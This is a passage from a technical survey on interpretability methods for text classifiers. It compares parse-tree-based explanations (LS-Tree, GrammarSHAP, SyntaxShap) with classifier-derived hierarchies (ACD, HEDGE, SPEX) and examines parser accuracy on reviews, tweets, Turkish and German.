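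| LSTM | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.684 |
| BERT | 0.465 | 0.321 | 0.476 |

They conclude that BERT was the least linear of the four. That is likely, but a low correlation could also mean that BERT had learned different weights for individual words. An important interaction can also occur when the correlation is high. For "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's correlation was 0.938, yet the node joining "Funny" to "but perilously slight" had the highest signed interaction score in the tree.

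They then looked at words that signal negation or contrast. For each one, they compared the score of the word alone with the score of its parent, the node where it joins its neighbors. These are the SST results, as multiples of the average node's score for that classifier:

| Classifier | "not" alone | Parent of "not" | "but" alone | Parent of "but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 6.318 | 0 | 0.079 | 0 |
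| CNN | 4.592 | 1.673 | 1.444 | 1.694 |
| LSTM | 2.580 | 1.746 | 0.453 | 1.502 |
| BERT | 4.383 | 1.714 | 1.760 | 2.148 |

BERT had the strongest interaction around "but". The three neural classifiers look almost the same around "not" in relative terms, but BERT's interactions were larger in absolute terms because its average node had a much higher score (1.238, against 0.79 for the LSTM and 0.634 for the CNN).

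BERT's 4.383 and 1.714 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that "not" matters more by itself than in combination. The LS-Tree score for a single word is the classifier's response to that word alone. For a larger phrase, fitting shrinks the interaction, as in the example, where an interaction of 3 became a score of 1.41.

The pair shows that a lone "not" strongly affects BERT's output and that BERT also combines "not" with the words around it. Chen and Jordan suggest that the effect is strong because "not" is more common in one class than in the other. The bag-of-words model's even higher score for "not" supports this, since that model can learn only from how often words occur with each label.

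This makes "not" a risky one-word rationale. It can keep a negative label by itself, as in the STEP example, but the reader wouldn't learn what the reviewer negated. In a positive review that says "not bad at all", a search for label-keeping phrases would probably reject "not", even though the praise depends on it. The parent of "not" is the better rationale when it has a high interaction score.

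The word "while" provides a more direct check, because it signals contrast only in some sentences. With BERT, the parent of "while" scored 2.167 times the average in a Yelp review where the word meant "whereas", but only 0.062 times the average where it meant "during the time that" and 0.082 times in "for a while". The LSTM's scores differed less, at 2.155, 1.761 and 0.465 respectively. The contrastive use scored highest with both models, as expected, but there was only one review for each meaning.

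### Phrases that are not siblings

LS-Tree detects interactions only between *siblings*, nodes with the same parent. In the film sentence, "is", "not" and "very interesting" are siblings, and one score covers all three, so it can't show that "is" plays no real part in the interaction. Interactions between words in distant branches are even harder to isolate. "Nobody" and "laughed" in the earlier example share only the root node, whose score also reflects every other word in the sentence.

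LS-Tree also treats sentences as independent. In "Critics called it a masterpiece. They were wrong", the second sentence reverses the first, but LS-Tree would score the first as praise and the second as criticism. The classifier already runs on the extra node that joins the sentence trees, so that node's interaction score could help. The score would be informative for a two-sentence review, but in a review of fifteen sentences it wouldn't show which ones were involved.

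A direct test works for any two phrases *p* and *q* that don't overlap, wherever they are:

```
interaction = m(x) − m(x \ p) − m(x \ q) + m(x \ p and q)
```

A 20-word sentence with a binary tree has at least 361 such pairs, so testing them all takes about 400 or more runs, compared with 39 for LS-Tree. Oh tests fewer pairs by first measuring how each feature interacts with everything else, then testing pairs only among the 12 that interact most. For phrases, that would mean at most 66 pairs and about 150 runs in total.

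### Shapley values with a parse tree

Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) presented *GrammarSHAP* at a workshop on learning with natural language supervision. The method computes Shapley values for phrases instead of words. At each level of a constituency tree, it treats every phrase as one unit and estimates the values by masking different combinations of units. The reader sees scores for single words, then for short phrases, and so on up to whole sentences.

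These levels hide the interaction in "not good". Its words have Shapley values of 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2, the value of the phrase. Each word's score includes 1.5 from the interaction of 3, but to the reader the words seem to contribute independently. The same thing happens whenever words interact only in pairs, because Shapley values divide each pair's interaction equally between its two words.

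Mosca and colleagues tested GrammarSHAP on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On a laptop, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds per text, compared with 3,554 seconds for adding up ordinary word-level Shapley values and 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP, which groups words without a parser. GrammarSHAP was faster than the word-level method largely because it replaced words with a mask token instead of words from sample texts, a change they credit with a 60-fold speed-up. They judged the explanations by looking at examples and left measurement for later, so there is no evidence yet that the grammatical phrases made the explanations more faithful.

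Cao and colleagues' SCAR also gives each unit a share of the credit but does not score interactions between units separately. Its nested groups produce a variant called *Owen values*.

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, use a dependency tree instead. They explain how a language model predicts the next word rather than how a classifier chooses a label. SyntaxShap tests a word only in combinations that follow the levels of the tree. If "is" is at the top of the film sentence, "film", "not" and "interesting" are on the next level, and "The" and "very" are at the bottom. The score for "not" is then the average effect of adding it to these five selections:

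```
(nothing)
is
film is
is interesting
film is interesting
```

Ordinary Shapley values would use 32 selections. Under the restriction, "not" never joins a selection containing "very", and the word scores no longer have to add up to the total.

SyntaxShap's results were mixed. One test kept only the top-ranked half of the words and measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words changed, where lower is better. On Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap beat all the older methods, scoring between 0.499 and 0.638 on three datasets, compared with 0.574 to 0.711 for random word rankings. On GPT-2, removing one word at a time did better than SyntaxShap on all three datasets. Amara and colleagues note that their method handles one sentence at a time and depends on a correct parse.

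### Does "not" work as a word or as part of a phrase?

Amara and colleagues also examined 22 cases where Mistral 7B seemed to ignore a negation, as in "A father is not a father". They expected "not" to have low importance in these cases, but they report that SyntaxShap ranked the negation first in more than 80% of them. Their highlighted conclusion, however, is that important words received low scores, so it's unclear which result they mean to emphasize.

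A high rank wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because a word can change the probabilities a lot without changing which answer comes first. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues measured this in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), using pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. Mistral 7B put the right answer first for only 45.2% of the negated prompts, but adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction 95.1% of the time. Attention in the later layers caused some of the errors by favoring words associated with the negated concept. Switching off that attention raised the accuracy to 65.9%.

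Zhou and colleagues also investigated whether models suppress the negated idea or build a representation of the whole negative phrase. In Llama-3.1-8B they found signs of both, but mostly the second. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", for example, the middle layers promoted "solid". Words related to the negative phrase were among the most promoted in over 80% of examples, and words related to the negated idea were among the most suppressed in over 30%. This is a good reason to show "not" together with what it negates. However, the evidence comes from short word-prediction prompts, and a sentiment classifier may also have learned to treat "not" by itself as a sign of negative sentiment.

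### Finding interactions without a tree

Newer methods can search for interactions among all the words in a text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which makes little sense for "fails". SPEX identifies the double negative "never fails" as an interaction. A parser would usually group "fails" with "to impress" before adding "never", so "never fails" wouldn't be a constituent, and LS-Tree couldn't score the pair as a unit.

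SPEX masks many different sets of words and looks for a small number of interactions that explain the changes in the output. This works for texts of up to about 1,000 words, but only if few interactions matter, and it can take tens of thousands of runs of the classifier. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. It uses the fact that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. In 20 texts from a sentiment task and 20 examples from an image-captioning task, dropping one member from a strong interaction left a group that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore trains decision trees, which are good at learning this pattern, to imitate the classifier on masked texts, and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

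For a 256-word review, their experiments would use between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, while LS-Tree needs at most 511. The extra runs allow them to find interactions between sentences, or between words that don't share a small constituent.

Syntax can still give some guidance on which phrases to test together. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured how pairs of words interact when BERT and GPT-2 predict another word. Distance in the text mattered most, and neighboring words interacted much more than distant ones. Among pairs the same distance apart, those with fewer links between them in a dependency tree tended to interact more, especially in BERT. A search that started with siblings in the tree and then added pairs of neighboring words from different branches would cover both patterns and take far fewer model runs than testing every pair.

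## Whether the parse tree matches how the classifier groups words

Words that are close together in a parse tree tend to interact more in models such as BERT, but this is only a tendency. In a particular sentence, the classifier may combine the words in some other way. Explaining a classifier with constituents is therefore open to this objection:

1. The parser is a separate program, and it produces the same tree however the classifier processes the sentence.
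2. The classifier may rely on single words, on the position of words in the text, or on groups that cross phrase boundaries.
3. A tidy phrase from the tree can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

In methods like STEP and LS-Tree, the parser is independent of the classifier. Chen and Jordan, for example, used parse trees to explain both BERT and a bag-of-words model, which can't combine words. The claim that classifiers rely on the same word groupings as the parse tree needs evidence.

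### Classifying shuffled sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on several tasks. They kept sentences that each classifier had labeled correctly, with equal numbers of each label, and ran the classifiers again on altered versions. These are the average percentages that stayed correct:

| Change to the sentence | Film sentiment (SST-2) | Grammatical or not (CoLA) |
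|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single words | 84.0 | 50.7 |
| Shuffle two-word pieces | 88.4 | 54.0 |
| Shuffle three-word pieces | 90.6 | 56.4 |
| Swap two nouns | 97.8 | 71.8 |

On the grammar task, the classifiers labeled most shuffled sentences unacceptable. The same language models can therefore use word order when the task requires it.

Sentiment predictions mostly didn't depend on word order. Shuffling single words breaks up nearly every phrase in the tree, but it changed only 16% of the sentiment labels. The share of predictions that depended on order could be about twice that, because a prediction that becomes random is still correct half the time. Keeping three-word pieces intact, without regard to grammar, prevented about 40% of the changes, so some of the word groups that matter must be short and local. Comparing the effect of shuffling whole constituents with that of shuffling arbitrary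 pieces of the same length could show whether grammar has any further role.

Many of the sentences seem to depend on one word. RoBERTa classified "the film 's performances are thrilling" as positive with complete confidence, and did the same for three scrambled versions. Pham and colleagues estimate that the most important word is enough to predict at least 60% of the SST-2 labels. They are probably too confident in this estimate. They used only sentences whose classification stayed the same after five different shuffles, and they looked up the top words in a dictionary of positive and negative words that contained only about 57% of them. They seem to have assumed that the words missing from the dictionary were as informative as the rest.

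In another experiment, they trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped before training it on sentiment. Its accuracy on shuffled reviews was then 77%, compared with 84% for ordinary RoBERTa, so it relied more on word order. On normal reviews the two were almost equally accurate, at 94.2% and 94.5%. A parser works independently of the classifier, so it would give both the same trees even though they rely on word order to different degrees.

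Later work hasn't settled how much language models depend on order. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that they can still perform tasks on scrambled text, while *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) describes transformers as often relying heavily on surface word order. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always made large language models less accurate, especially when the input was long. Even reordering the answers in a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy, and no selected phrase could explain that drop because the wording of each answer stayed the same.

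### Encoded syntax and used syntax

A language model may represent syntax in detail even if a classifier built on it makes little use of word order. Researchers look for such representations with *probes*, small models that they train to read a property from a network's internal vectors. One well-known probe learns a matrix *B* that makes distances between word vectors match distances in a dependency tree:

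```
|B(h_i − h_j)|²  ≈  number of links between words i and j
```

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose vectors match the parse tree better also handle grammar better. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, then checked how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

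None of the probes predicted these results significantly. For the probe above, the score explained about 5% of the variation between models (*p* = 0.117). On some of the hardest sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between a subject and its verb, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases.

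The models may still use syntax in a form these probes don't capture. But finding a parse tree in a model's vectors is weak evidence that its decisions follow the tree, and classifying sentiment requires following it even less than judging grammar does.

There is better evidence that language models can use constituents. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told ChatGPT that a man named John would say "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The prompt did not mention phrases or deletion. The answer "We put together" removes "some orders", which is a complete constituent, while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not.

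In one experiment with matched English and Chinese sentences, ChatGPT removed a complete constituent in 87% of the English tests and 43% of the Chinese ones. People did so in 93% of the English tests and 97% of the Chinese ones. All four figures were well above chance. A small LSTM trained only on this task did no better than chance after one example. Liu and colleagues combined ChatGPT's answers to many prompts into a tree for each sentence. These trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions and overlapped with linguists' trees more than expected by chance.

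Every example in these prompts removed a constituent, so finding constituents helped with the task. A classifier of film reviews can more easily get the right answer from words like "thrilling". The 2024 results make it more likely that a classifier could group words as a parser does, but not that it did so for a given review.

### When the classifier chooses among the tree's phrases

One reply to the objection is that the tree only supplies candidate phrases, and the classifier's output determines which one becomes the explanation. If the classifier gives "is not very interesting" a 0.93 probability of being negative, that probability is the same no matter where the phrase came from.

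How well this reply works depends on what the classifier relied on. Single words cause little trouble because every word is in the tree, so a search for minimal sufficient constituents could return "thrilling" by itself instead of the clause around it. Position is a bigger problem, because running the classifier on a phrase alone discards the phrase's place in the text. The reply fails for groups of words that cross phrase boundaries. The search never considers them, and readers can't tell from the explanation that a better group was left out.

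For short texts, a program can easily check for groups the tree misses by scoring every contiguous span and comparing the best constituent with the best span of the same length. If the scores are close, using the tree loses little. A second check is to shuffle the words inside the chosen phrase. If the probability hardly changes, the classifier didn't rely on their order, so the explanation should present them as separate words.

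### Building the hierarchy from the classifier

Another response is to do without the parser and use the classifier's behavior to decide which words belong together. ACD, the clustering method from *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, builds upward from single words. It scores the words by contextual decomposition, selects the highest-scoring ones, and tries extending each by one neighboring word. The extensions that raise the score most come next:

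```
priority = score(longer phrase) − score(shorter phrase)
```

ACD repeats this until the hierarchy includes every word. In a toy example, it combines the words in "not very good" in the same order as a parse tree. In a real review that an LSTM misclassified as positive, ACD found "a great ensemble cast" (positive) and a longer negative phrase beginning with the "n't" of a contraction. The prediction went wrong only where these two phrases joined. A parser would produce the first phrase but probably not the second, because the second starts partway through the verb phrase.

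HEDGE works in the opposite direction. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and repeatedly split it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. One of their examples is the negative review "a waste of good performance". With invented probabilities of "negative", and 0.50 for an empty text, the first step looks like this:

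| Left side | Right side | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.50) | waste of good performance (0.95) | 0.00 |
| a waste (0.90) | of good performance (0.15) | 0.40 |
| a waste of (0.92) | good performance (0.12) | 0.41 |
| a waste of good (0.96) | performance (0.45) | 0.04 |

The whole phrase has a probability of 0.95, so the second row is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.40. HEDGE makes the first split after "a". Later steps also average over neighboring pieces being present or absent, but if "a" has no effect, the remaining interactions stay the same, so the next split comes before "performance" and leaves "waste of good" as a unit.

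In Chen and colleagues' real example, the review "a waste of good performance", "waste of good" was also the most important span. A parser would divide the review into "a waste" and "of good performance", so "waste of good" takes part of each. It is one of the review's six spans, out of 15, that are not constituents. A tree-based method would probably return "a waste", which reads better but doesn't show how "waste" overrides "good". The smallest constituent that contains both words is the whole review.

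HEDGE treats the lowest interaction as the weakest, even if it is strongly negative. In an earlier example, "dull" and "awful" had an interaction of −0.43 because either word was enough on its own. HEDGE would favor separating them first, although each strongly affects the other's contribution.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, avoid this by using absolute values. They start from single words and repeatedly merge two neighbors. Their example of an interaction is "green hand", an expression for a novice, whose meaning doesn't come from the color and the body part separately. They use Shapley values to compare what a group contributes as a unit with what its words contribute separately. The pair with the highest ratio merges next:

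```
ratio(a, b) = |I(a,b)| / ( |I(a,b)| + |I(a′,a)| + |I(b,b′)|
                            + |contribution of a|
                            + |contribution of b| )
```

Here *I* is the interaction between two neighbors, *a′* is the piece to the left of *a*, and *b′* is the piece to the right of *b*. Two words merge early if their interaction is strong compared with their separate contributions and their interactions with other neighbors.

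Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,048 artificial models with known groups of yes-or-no inputs. Half of the models combined the inputs in each group with AND and then joined the groups with OR, and the rest did the reverse. The interaction trees recovered about 98% of the true groups. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the groups joined internally by AND but none of those joined by OR, probably because inputs joined by OR are redundant and so have negative interactions.

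All three methods produce only continuous spans. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that this restriction is also imposed from outside the classifier, since a transformer relates all the words in a text in parallel. Their method merges the two clusters that most affect each other's scores, wherever the words are. In "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", one cluster combines "courage" with "is inspiring".

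The words in that cluster are grammatically related, even though they don't form a constituent. "Courage" is the main noun of the subject, and "is inspiring" is the predicate. A dependency tree would connect them closely, so the mismatch here is with constituency trees rather than with syntax in general.

### Overlap with syntactic trees

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap directly by comparing their interaction trees with trees from the Berkeley Neural Parser. The scores are F1, which would be 100 for identical trees:

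| Source of the tree | Film sentiment (SST-2) | Grammatical or not (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.7 | 36.1 |
| ELMo | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| CNN | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| LSTM | 29.1 | 12.7 |
| Transformer | 23.5 | 3.5 |
| Random merging | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Always branching to the right | 47.4 | 60.5 |

BERT's trees for sentiment matched the parser's only slightly better than random trees did. The overlap was twice as high on the grammar task, which fits the finding that shuffling affects grammar judgments much more than sentiment. The last row shows how much of English syntax can be reproduced without a classifier, just by splitting off the first word, then the next, and so on.

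This is the strongest evidence that sentiment classifiers don't group words as a parser does, but the low overlap could have other causes. The interaction trees always have two branches at each node, while the parser's can have more, so a perfect score is often impossible. The method also builds a complete tree even when the interactions are too weak to indicate one. BERT's Shapley estimates were the least stable of any model's, and noise in those estimates would make its trees more like random ones.

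Interactions between words can also follow patterns other than grammar. Singhvi and colleagues found that words in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", often interacted more strongly than other words at the same distance. Butler and colleagues found nested groups of interacting words in large language models, and these groups don't have to be grammatical phrases.

### Deletion tests

A study would have to compare the two directly to show that hierarchies derived from the classifier are more faithful than parse trees. None of these four studies deleted phrases from both a parser's tree and its own hierarchy to see which phrases mattered more to the classifier.

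Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words that HEDGE ranked highest in SST sentences. BERT's probability for the label fell by an average of 0.479, compared with 0.464 when they ranked words by removing them one at a time and 0.134 with LIME. But they took HEDGE's word scores from the bottom of the hierarchy, where the classifier scores each word alone, with padding in place of the others. A parse tree over the same words would have given the same ranking, so the test can't show whether HEDGE grouped the right words.

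Their *cohesion score* does involve groups, since it puts the words of the most important span back into the sentence at random positions and measures how far the label's probability falls. For an LSTM on SST, the average fall was 0.020 with HEDGE and 0.015 with ACD. HEDGE scored 0.124 on BERT, but Zhang and colleagues got only 0.033 when they reimplemented it, against 0.037 for their own trees. The implementation can evidently affect the score much more than the choice of method.

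Ju and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2 and on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. They removed whole clusters, totaling 10% or 20% of the words, by deleting them or replacing them with padding. Their method lowered the label's probability by an average of 62.8 points, versus 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. A version that merged only neighboring clusters did worse than the unrestricted one at every level of deletion.

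Some of that advantage may come from the unrestricted method's freedom to merge any pair of clusters, since a larger search is more likely to find an odd set of words whose removal disrupts the classifier. Their other control, merging at random, doesn't rule this out because it doesn't search for the best pair. Zhang and colleagues found little need for distant merges on SST-2. In BERT's first five merges, a non-adjacent pair interacted more strongly than the chosen neighbors in at most 3% of cases, although the figure reached 19% for an LSTM.

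Unrestricted merging also takes more computation, since the number of attribution scores grows with the square of the text's length. *PE* (2024) criticizes the amount of computation and proposes a faster method. It also points out that neither HEDGE nor the method of Ju and colleagues uses syntactic information.

People can make sense of some of these groups. Chen and colleagues showed nine annotators the top phrase, of at most five words, for each of 100 reviews and asked them to guess the classifier's prediction. With an LSTM, the annotators were right 89% of the time using HEDGE, 85% using LIME and 68% using ACD. With BERT, they were right only 75% of the time using HEDGE. In a study of ACD, eleven graduate students tried to identify the more accurate of two LSTMs. They did better with ACD than with occlusion or integrated gradients, but not significantly better than with contextual decomposition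 alone, so the study doesn't show that the hierarchy itself helped.

### Classifiers that compute over a parse tree

If the classifier itself follows the parse tree, there is no mismatch to explain. Socher and colleagues' recursive networks of 2013 do this. They represent each word by a vector and combine the vectors in the order given by the tree. In the simplest version:

```
parent = tanh( W · [left child ; right child] )
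label probabilities = softmax( W_s · parent )
```

The network uses the same weights at every node. For the film sentence, it computes a vector for "very interesting", combines that with the vector for "not", and continues up to the root, whose vector determines the sentence's label. Socher and colleagues' best version also multiplies the children's vectors together, so "not" can more easily change the effect of the phrase it joins.

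In this design, the words in a constituent affect the label only through that constituent's vector. If two versions of a phrase had the same vector, the rest of the computation would be identical. As in Hu and colleagues' model, the vector contains nothing from the surrounding text. This kind of classifier therefore uses the tree's groups to reach its decision.

The guarantee doesn't identify the phrase that mattered most. A node labeled "negative" may have little influence on the root, because later steps can reduce or reverse its effect. The node's vector also contains more information than its label. A method still has to test phrases by removing or replacing them, as it would with any other classifier.

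Socher and colleagues' best tree-based network was also less accurate than BERT. It labeled 85.4% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, while the BERT model that Chen and colleagues explained in 2020 labeled 92.4% correctly. Zhang and colleagues give this kind of trade-off as a reason to explain an existing network instead of building a tree into a new one.

*From Text to Graph* (April 2025) uses a parser to turn each sentence into a constituency tree, then trains a graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbors, to reproduce BERT's labels. A program called SubgraphX then searches for a small connected part of the tree that preserves the network's prediction.

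The graph network uses the parse tree in its computation, but BERT does not. On SST-2, BERT had an F1 of 0.92 and the graph network 0.85. If both scores are measured against the correct labels and are close to accuracy, the two models disagree on at least 7% of sentences and could disagree on as many as 23%. On those sentences, an explanation of the graph network's decision does not explain BERT's. Even where the models agree on the label, they may reach it in different ways.

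The explanations can also be misleading about the graph network. Its vector for each word comes from running BERT on the whole sentence, so, as in SelfExplain, the vector can include context that the explanation doesn't show. With the best settings the search found, SubgraphX selected at most two nodes of the graph, but the method then reports all the words in the branch beneath them, so a reader sees a complete phrase.

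## Parser errors, informal writing and long documents

A tree-based explanation can go wrong because the parser may build the wrong tree before the classifier processes any phrases. How often this happens depends mostly on the kind of text.

### One wrong attachment

Take the one-line review "They made a waste of time with a great cast". The correct tree attaches "with a great cast" to the verb, since the cast is what the filmmakers had to work with. A parser could easily attach it to "time" instead (PP is a prepositional phrase):

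```
correct:  (S (NP They)
             (VP made
                 (NP (NP a waste) (PP of (NP time)))
                 (PP with (NP a great cast))))

wrong:    (S (NP They)
             (VP made
                 (NP (NP a waste)
                     (PP of (NP (NP time)
                                (PP with (NP a great cast)))))))
```

The wrong tree has no node for "a waste of time", so that phrase can't be the rationale. It has a node for "time with a great cast", which the reviewer never meant as a unit and which a classifier would probably label positive. Suppose "a waste of time" has a 0.96 probability of being negative, "a waste of time with a great cast" has 0.91, and every other constituent inside them has less than 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the correct tree gives "a waste of time" as the minimal sufficient constituent, while the wrong tree gives the longer phrase, which includes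 praise for the cast.

The usual measure of a parser's accuracy is *bracket F1*. It compares the parser's brackets with those in a tree that a person has checked, ignoring the tags on single words. A bracket is correct only if it has the right words and the right label:

```
precision = correct brackets / brackets in the parser's tree  = 7/10
recall    = correct brackets / brackets in the checked tree   = 7/9
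F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)     = 0.74
```

Papers usually multiply F1 by 100. The score doesn't quite measure what an explanation method needs, because putting the wrong label on the right words lowers F1 but leaves the candidate phrase on the list. Missing "of time" also lowers F1 as much as missing "a waste of time", though only the second matters to the explanation.

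SelfExplain used a parser that Kitaev and Klein published in 2018. The parser scores every possible span for every label and picks the tree whose spans have the highest total score. The same scores can rank alternative trees, so an explanation method could pool the candidate phrases from the best few trees. In this example, pooling adds only two phrases to the wrong tree's list, and one of them is "a waste of time".

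### Accuracy outside the news

The Kitaev and Klein parser is still in use. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) uses it to parse utterances by people and by language models. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained a version built on BERT with *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on other kinds of text:

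| Text | F1 | Sentences with a perfect tree |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 95.64 | 55% |
| General prose (Brown corpus) | 93.10 | 49% |
| Web text | 88.72 | 42% |
| Biomedical text | 87.54 | 17% |

Even on news text, the parser made at least one mistake in nearly half the sentences. Adding BERT removed about the same share of errors on news (35%) as on web text (37%), so it didn't make the parser less dependent on the kind of text it was trained on.

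Reviews are harder still. *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021) introduced a test set of hand-annotated trees from five sources: Amazon reviews, Reddit, European Court of Human Rights cases, fiction and chat. All three parsers in the next table learned from news trees, and the second also trained on artificial trees for the new domains. The scores are F1:

| Domain | Kitaev and Klein | With artificial trees | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B |
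|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 92.07 | 93.22 | 85.73 |
| Forum | 86.92 | 88.13 | 82.64 |
| Literature | 86.28 | 87.50 | 79.76 |
| Dialogue | 86.10 | 87.92 | 84.20 |
| Reviews | 84.32 | 85.86 | 81.41 |

Sentiment explanations mostly deal with reviews, and that is where the Kitaev and Klein parser did worst, with roughly one bracket in six wrong.

The first two columns come from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing*. They parsed sentences from each domain, deleted most of the words from the trees, and had GPT-4 fill the gaps with new words, which produced 10,000 extra trees for training. They used this indirect method because language models parsed sentences poorly.

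The Qwen column comes from *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), whose later revision includes models from 2024. Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned on parse trees of news text, scored 96.04 on news, slightly above the 95.72 of a parser with Kitaev and Klein's design, but it scored lower than that parser on all five other domains.

A language model used as a parser writes out the whole tree as text, so it can leave a bracket open, drop a word or change one. Without fine-tuning or examples, Qwen2.5-72B produced malformed trees for 28% of the review sentences and 51% of the literary ones. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B did so for 5% and 16%. Bai and colleagues also found altered words, such as "81" in place of "84". An explanation built on such a tree could quote something the text doesn't contain, but a program can catch this by comparing the tree's words with the original. Newer models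 may make fewer of these mistakes.

*Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) fine-tuned the language model BART to copy a sentence while inserting brackets. The resulting parser scored 96.24 on English news, while the best earlier parser in the comparison, from 2020, scored 96.40, so accuracy on such text has hardly changed in six years.

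Their parser was less accurate on long constituents, partly because an early mistake affects everything the model outputs afterwards. This matters more for a search that works down from the root, because it starts with the long phrases, and one badly formed phrase can keep the search from finding good ones inside it. A search that works up from single words can often stop before it reaches the long phrases.

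### Tweets and uncleaned web text

Foster, Cetinoglu and colleagues (2011) reported in *#hardtoparse* that a dependency parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal* showed a "drastic drop" in accuracy on tweets, much of it caused by wrong part-of-speech tags. Wrong tags can also mislead a constituency parser. If it takes "sux" in "this film sux" for a noun, it may treat the whole tweet as a noun phrase. This error does little harm because "sux" is still a candidate as a single word, but such errors can do more harm in longer tweets.

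More recently, Carslaw, Milton and colleagues (2025) used the Kitaev and Klein parser on uncleaned web text in *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data*. They looked for embedded clauses, such as "that John likes chocolate" in "Mary hopes that John likes chocolate". When their program detected a clause, it had the right words 87% of the time, compared with 50% for a simpler program that matched word patterns. Parser mistakes were the largest cause of the remaining failures. In one case, the parser mistook an embedded question for a relative clause, which describes a noun.

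The true failure rate is probably higher, because Carslaw and colleagues used the same parser to choose the test sentences and discarded any in which it found no subordinate clause. The test could therefore easily have left out clauses that the parser missed completely.

STEP's evaluation on depression tweets doesn't separate the parser's mistakes from the classifier's, so a poor phrase could come from either. Correcting the spelling before parsing might help, but the method would then have to map each phrase back to the original words, because the classifier read the uncorrected text.

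Related work often doesn't measure the effect of parser errors either. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), which trains language models on parse trees, warns that parsing errors may carry over into the models but doesn't measure how much. A simple experiment would measure the effect on explanations. The five-domain test set has 1,000 review sentences with hand-made trees, and running the same explanation method on those trees and on a parser's trees would show how often the chosen phrase changes.

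### Subtrees that make no sense

Some bad phrases have causes other than parser errors. Aydın (2020), in *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish*, a doctoral thesis that appeared online in late 2025, reports that a constituency component sometimes failed to produce meaningful subtrees. Despite the title, this component was meant to find the part of an English restaurant or laptop review that expresses an opinion about one aspect, such as the food.

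It started at the aspect word and climbed the tree until it reached a node that Stanford CoreNLP had labeled positive or negative. Everything under that node became the subtree. For the aspect "food" in "it is the best French food you will find in the area", the climb stopped at "French food", before reaching "best", because the software labeled "French" positive.

"French food" is a valid constituent, so this failure came from the stopping rule and the sentiment labels. A rule based on the classifier's scores would probably have continued further up the same tree.

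Aydın also tried a dependency parser, which kept the whole clause. Feeding the subtrees to a recurrent network gave these accuracies:

| Source of subtrees | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00% | 73.80% |
| Constituency parser | 80.27% | 74.20% |
| Dependency parser | 80.90% | 76.15% |

The dependency version classified about 7 more of the 1,121 restaurant aspects correctly than the constituency version, and about 12 more of the 639 laptop aspects. It also used different rules for cutting the tree, different sentiment labels and better initial word vectors, so the gap is weak evidence about which kind of tree is better.

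### Other languages

Turkish, which the thesis also covers, raises a different problem because it builds long words out of suffixes, and a suffix can negate a verb. "Beğendim" means "I liked it" and "beğenmedim" means "I didn't like it". A constituency tree whose smallest units are words can't separate the "not" from the "like". Aydın got the best results by keeping only the suffixes that best distinguished positive from negative texts. On Turkish film reviews, this classifier was 90.98% accurate, compared with 89.61% using complete words and 88.72% using roots alone. An explanation method for Turkish could likewise add a level below the word to the tree.

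In German, word order is more often the problem. "Gefallen hat mir der Film nicht" means "I did not like the film", with the word for "pleased" at the start and "not" at the end. Some treebanks allow constituents with gaps, which can join such words without including everything between them, but parsers are less accurate on these constituents. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid's best scores on two German treebanks were 87.5 and 88.5 overall, but 62.0 and 58.5 on constituents with gaps, where the best earlier parsers reached 71.0 and 76.6.

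### Why long documents are difficult

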